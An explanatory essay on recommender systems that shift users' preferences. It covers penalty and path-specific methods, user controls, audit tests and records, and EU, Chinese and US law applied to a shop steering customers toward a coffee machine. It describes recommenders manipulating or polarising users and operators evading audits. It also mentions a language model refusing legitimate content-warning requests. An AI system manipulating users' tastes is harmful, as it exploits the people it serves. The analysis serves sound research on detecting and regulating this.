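A recommender that maximises long-term engagement can gain by moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers estimate this shift before releasing a system, and then penalise it.

The researchers make the estimate from old logs of the lists users saw and the items they picked. They assume that users are more likely to pick an item the better it matches their present preferences, and they train a neural network to infer the preferences that best explain each choice. To test a new recommender, they have it produce a list, use the network to predict what the user would pick, add that item to the history and repeat. They run this simulation many times to predict where the preferences of a whole group of users would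 end up.

The penalty needs a "safe" baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use two. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. The new objective is:

objective = match with current preferences + a × match with initial preferences + b × match with preferences under random recommendations

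Suppose Eric's taste began at (0.9, 0.1), is now at (0.5, 0.6), and would have reached (0.7, 0.3) if he had been shown random films. Judged by his current taste alone, *The Notebook* at (0, 1) scores 0.6 and a space adventure at (1, 0) scores 0.5. If a and b are both 1, the space adventure scores 2.1 and *The Notebook* scores 1.0. The system therefore gains little by giving Eric a taste that he lacked at the start and would not have developed with random films.

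The researchers tested this on simulated users. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows how well the items users picked matched each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
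| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the most engagement with items that would have been worth nothing to the same users if their tastes had not changed. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a commercial platform might disagree. The penalised system's high sum is unsurprising, since the system was trained to maximise it.

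These results assume exact knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the penalised system on their learned model instead, its true score was still 15.52. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating systems, and estimated a score of 7.17 for an unpenalised system whose true score was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised systems well above the unpenalised ones, so a designer could use it to detect a bad system but would underestimate the problem.

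Neither baseline is clearly right. If the baseline is initial preferences, the penalty also covers changes that Eric wanted, as Dean and Morgenstern's reward does. Random recommendations depend on the catalogue, so a drift toward romance looks natural on a service that stocks mostly romances. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences people would form if they could consider all available content, but nobody can observe those.

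### Removing the incentive to change preferences

A recommendation can earn future clicks by giving users what they like now or by changing what they like. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the second effect from the reward. The software scores each recommendation as if the user's preferences would develop in some default way, whatever it shows. This avoids having to decide which preferences are good.

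In the earlier example, accepting *Avatar* raised Eric's match with *The Notebook* from 0.10 to 0.20. An ordinary long-term objective gives *Avatar* credit for that increase. The new objective keeps the match at 0.10 in its calculation, so *Avatar* gets credit only for its own appeal. The default can be Eric's present preferences, a rule for how tastes usually develop, or a forecast of his tastes under a recommender the designers trust.

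Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10, while the long route earns 1. The modified agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short one. In the same way, the modified recommender has no incentive to make Eric like romances, but it recommends them if he comes to like them.

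In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed preference drift without noticeably reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate recommendations changed them more because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive to steer users is therefore enough only if people's preferences withstand unintended influence, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

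Under this method, the agents that learned to polarise users for clicks would not have benefited from doing so. The method would remove a steering recommender's whole objective, because every path has an interest gain of zero if the calculation ignores effects on preferences. An operator who wants to steer therefore won't adopt it. They could adopt Carroll and colleagues' penalty, but with a weight close to zero or a convenient baseline. Carroll and colleagues' method of predicting how a recommender will change users would also help them plan a path.

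### Letting users set the target

Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want to see, and *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) lists several recent examples. Meta announced in October 2026 that Facebook users could describe their interests in their own words, and that recommendations could change within the same session. Instagram has topic controls, Threads lets people address its algorithm in a public post, and TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters. But Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals, and TikTok states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

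*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) measures how well recommenders follow requests for more or less of something, such as mysteries or films in which a dog dies. A language model writes a profile of a user from 50 films in the user's history, and the researchers add a request to it. They compare how the system ranks 100 films, half of which fit the description in the request, before and after the addition. The score is the change in the chance that a randomly chosen film that fits ranks above one that doesn't.

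| Type of request | Asking for more | Asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| 19 genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| 75 content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| All 94 | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| All 94, with labels showing which films fit | +0.130 | −0.168 |

The effects were in the right direction but small. Asking for less of something changed the order of about three in every 100 pairs of films. For films in which a dog dies, the change was about one pair in 1,000. The labels made a large difference, so a large part of the problem is that the model lacks information about what happens in each film. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B, and a current one would probably have more of that information.

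When users asked for less of something, a faster system that compared embeddings of the profile and film descriptions moved films containing it up (+0.047), probably because any mention of a subject brings the profile closer to it. Zhou and colleagues also left out 53 content warnings because the language model often refused or misread the request, probably because of its safety training. People who want to avoid disturbing material could run into the same problem.

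*SteerEval* measures the ranking right after a request, not whether the effect lasts as the user keeps watching. If the system treats an instruction as one signal among many, later behaviour can cancel it. Suppose Eric asks for no romances, and the system takes 0.5 off their scores. If each romance he then watches with his sister adds 0.1 back, five of them undo his request.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how skipping videos or marking them "Not Interested" changes a TikTok feed. They had accounts watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each viewing history to several new accounts that each behaved differently. In a test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested".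 The button works, but it is hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

Some accounts then started watching the topic again. For those that had skipped it, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested". Users may want cooking videos to return, because people change their minds. But for someone trying to give up betting, a single lapse could bring the videos back.

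Trattner argues that an explicit pause should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, but a softer request to see less of something can adapt to the user's behaviour. This would solve Eric's problem while still letting the system learn his other interests.

Users can also try to control a feed by choosing what to click, but this takes discipline. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who decide deliberately whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. If a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a more worthwhile one for four, the person has to open the tempting one less than 40 percent of the time for a system that maximises viewing time to favour the worthwhile one. Only people who look far enough ahead find this worth the lost enjoyment. Shirali proves that a signal that takes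 a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look.

User controls don't help much against a hidden target. A user can ask for fewer coffee products but can't cancel a plan to sell them a coffee machine if they don't know about the plan. A control designed for steering would have to list the operator's current targets and let the user delete them.

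### Testing a recommender from outside

Researchers usually audit a platform with scripted test accounts. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 of them for up to 16 days. A language model decided which videos each account should watch, like and bookmark. The researchers tracked the mix of topics and political positions in each half hour of viewing.

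Most polarising topics did not dominate the feed. When accounts had shown interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking soon dominated. Among accounts that began with only a polarising topic, the main exception was US politics, which made up about 60 to 80 percent of videos. Four accounts then watched left-wing and right-wing videos equally. On a scale from −1 (all left-wing) to 1 (all right-wing), their political recommendations started at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8.

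Steering toward the left could explain that movement, but so could popular videos and current events, as Pecher and colleagues point out. A change in recommendations over time could result from steering toward a target, ordinary personalisation or a change in what people upload.

Test accounts can also miss steering. The platform may treat new accounts differently from established ones, as Pecher and colleagues acknowledge. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), a pilot experiment found that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok personalise an account politically. An operator that steers only people with a high impressionability score might not steer test accounts, because those accounts never behave like receptive customers.

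Copied accounts make a better test because they hold the history fixed. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four copies contained about as much cooking as the original's feed and far more than the feeds of fresh accounts. The feeds weren't identical because TikTok's recommendations are partly random. An auditor therefore has to compare many recommendations and needs a rule for how much difference is too much.

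Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, supply such a rule. An auditor gives the algorithm two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a hypothetical user's politics, and checks whether the feeds are similar enough. The auditor doesn't need to see the code or any real user's data. In a simple version for the share of a feed devoted to one subject, the algorithm fails if:

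(difference in shares)² ÷ [share × (1 − share)] ≥ (2 ÷ number of items) × 3.84

The value 3.84 sets the false alarm rate at about 5 percent. Suppose coffee products make up 6 of 30 recommendations in one feed and 12 of 30 in the other. The left side is 0.2² ÷ 0.16 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.256, so the algorithm just passes, although one feed has twice as many coffee products. With 1,000 items per feed, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points would make it fail.

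Cen and Shah base the test on a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as possible. If this user's decisions would be indistinguishable under the two feeds, everyone else's should be too. The guarantee is approximate and depends on long feeds and several statistical assumptions. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) develops a similar test that can work even if the algorithm changes over time.

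A platform can also pass Cen and Shah's test more easily by making its feeds more varied. They see this as an advantage because it rewards diversity, but an operator could use the same effect to hide a steering path among unrelated items.

A related proposal, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023), compares each feed with the one the same user would see without filtering. This baseline could be posts from accounts the user follows, in chronological order. Online shops have no such natural baseline, because someone has to choose how to order the products.

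### Changing the target while keeping the history fixed

The best test for steering would be to run the recommender twice on the same user history, changing only the operator's target. With an ordinary recommender, the results should differ only by chance. If the recommender uses Eric's history to suggest *The Abyss* when the target is *The Notebook*, but a nature film when the target is a documentary about whales, the target is influencing the recommendations.

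The auditor should run each version many times. If *The Abyss* comes first in 30 percent of runs with one target and 20 percent with the other, about 290 runs per target give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Software can easily do that many runs, but the auditor needs the operator's cooperation or a legal order, since an outsider can't change the target.

Some systems have no preset target for an auditor to replace. Xia and colleagues' recommender, for example, generates its own targets from a reward formula. If a shop's formula rewards profit, an auditor could swap the profit margins of two similar products and check whether the recommendations shift toward the one that now has the higher margin. If the software uses margins only during training, the auditor would have to retrain it with the margins swapped.

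A single feed can't reveal a path because a path is the order of items over time. Even a complete list of Eric's recommendations isn't enough, since an ordinary recommender that follows his changing taste could produce a similar sequence. Cen and Shah's main guarantee doesn't account for order either. It treats the items in a feed as independent draws, so thirty items in a carefully planned order get the same result as the same items shuffled.

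An auditor would need records like these for the whole period of the path:

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The user's history and the system's estimates at each step | Repeat the decision with the same inputs |
| Candidate items, with scores before and after re-ranking | See which items the target moved up |
| The target or reward formula, who set it and when | Change it and run the system again |
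| Software version and random seed | Check that the software reproduces the recommendations that people received |
| Acceptances, refusals and changes of route | Follow the path over several weeks |
| Impressionability scores and rules for selecting users | Find out whom the operator steered |

The software version matters because an operator could otherwise give the auditor a harmless copy. The records would reveal a lot about individual users, so someone would have to control access to them and decide how long to keep them.

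### How the law applies to a shop

Suppose an online shop makes an unusually large profit on a €600 coffee machine. It selects customers with high impressionability scores and, over two months, uses thirty recommendations to lead them to the machine, starting with coffee beans, then a grinder and a milk frother. Every description is accurate, everyone pays the same price, and the shop has no reason to think any of them are minors, but it never tells these customers that the machine was the goal.

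| Law | Who has to comply | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | €35 million or, for large companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences |
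| EU unfair commercial practices rules | All businesses dealing with consumers | In cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | All businesses dealing with consumers | 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission handles |
| China's recommendation rules | Recommendation services in mainland China | 100,000 yuan |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Usually no fine for a first offence |

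Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI since February 2025, and the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes software that produces recommendations. To prove manipulation, an authority would have to show that the shop used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It would also have to show that these techniques appreciably impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or were likely to cause significant harm.

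Hiding the target item from users supports a finding of manipulation, but the main obstacle is showing harm. Financial harm can count, though steering users toward an accurately described coffee machine at its normal price would rarely qualify. Steering them toward an expensive loan could. The Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's ability to choose. The Act's recitals also state that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

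Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being easy to influence isn't on that list. But the ban covers effects as well as intentions, so the shop could violate it if its scores mostly selected elderly people or people in debt and the steering caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

An authority would also need evidence of what customers would have done without the path. If 6 percent of steered customers bought the machine and 2 percent of a randomly chosen comparison group did, about two thirds of the purchases by steered customers were due to the steering, but nobody could tell which ones.

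The Digital Services Act covers the shop only if it is an online platform, such as a marketplace with outside sellers, and not if it sells only its own stock. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires covered platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and the ways users can influence them. If profit margin is one of the main criteria, the platform has to disclose it. But a customer couldn't learn from a general statement about commercial factors that the last four recommendations were meant to sell them a coffee machine.

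Once the Commission designates them, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, though the customers who most need this version may be the least likely to look for it. A customer who chose it would not be steered along a path based on their impressionability score, but the shop could still promote the machine to everyone.

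The Act also helps auditors. Pecher and colleagues cite Article 40(12) to justify using test accounts, although TikTok's terms of service prohibit them, because the study examined a systemic risk. Regulators can require the largest platforms to explain how their recommenders work, which is the most realistic way to get a test with different targets. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The Commission's provisional finding against TikTok's feed did not concern steering toward a chosen product.

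If a gatekeeper owns the shop and sells the machine under its own brand, Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bars it from ranking the machine more favourably than similar products from other sellers. Ranking includes the relative prominence of products in a marketplace, so individual recommendations could count. But the rule protects competitors rather than customers' tastes, so the final ranking could still look fair if earlier recommendations have changed what the customer wants, as with the speaker in the earlier example.

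The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the EU law that fits this shop best, because it covers all traders and does not require significant harm. It prohibits practices that violate professional standards and distort consumers' decisions. It also protects groups vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and a high impressionability score could be evidence of credulity. The shop would reply that enjoying new products doesn't make someone credulous.

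On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council had not taken positions by the following day, and the law would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force. The act's stated aim is to give people as much protection online as offline, according to the European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026).

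Article 10 of the proposal would ban all traders from operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, extending a rule that now applies only to online platforms. The ban might cover a planned path of recommendations, but a court would have to decide whether thirty screens that are each harmless can together make an interface manipulative.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. An authority could then examine how the shop kept customers following the path, as well as the final purchase. They also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. This could protect a grieving customer, for example, but only if the grief were serious enough to impair their judgement.

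The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The proposal seems to have dropped this useful protection. Its article on targeted advertising covers only minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health or political views. A separate ban on harmful personalised prices protects vulnerable consumers, but it doesn't apply when a recommender steers them toward an item that costs everyone the same.

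China's recommendation rules, which took effect in March 2022, come closest to requiring services to disclose a target. Article 16 requires services to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their recommendation algorithms. Article 17 requires them to offer either a version that isn't based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the labels used to profile them. If the shop operated in China, customers could remove a label such as "coffee lover", which would make it harder for the shop to steer them along the path.

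Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. Steering someone toward one coffee machine probably doesn't violate it, but steering the same people toward one expensive item after another might. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Selling a few dozen extra machines could cover the fine, so an order to suspend part of the service would be a greater threat.

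**US rules.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unfairness would be hard to prove in the shop's case because customers can decline to buy the machine. A deception case would be easier if the shop claimed to choose recommendations only for the customer's benefit. The Commission's $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon in 2025 was about signing people up for Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel, not about recommendations.

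Cen, Mądry and Shah identify three obstacles to stricter US regulation of social media feeds: the First Amendment's protection of free speech, trade secrets, and Section 230, a law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content. A shop that steers customers toward a coffee machine would have a weaker defence than a social network, because Section 230 doesn't cover the shop's own product descriptions and commercial speech gets less constitutional protection. New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict personalised feeds for minors, but these laws target social media and would not help the shop's adult customers.
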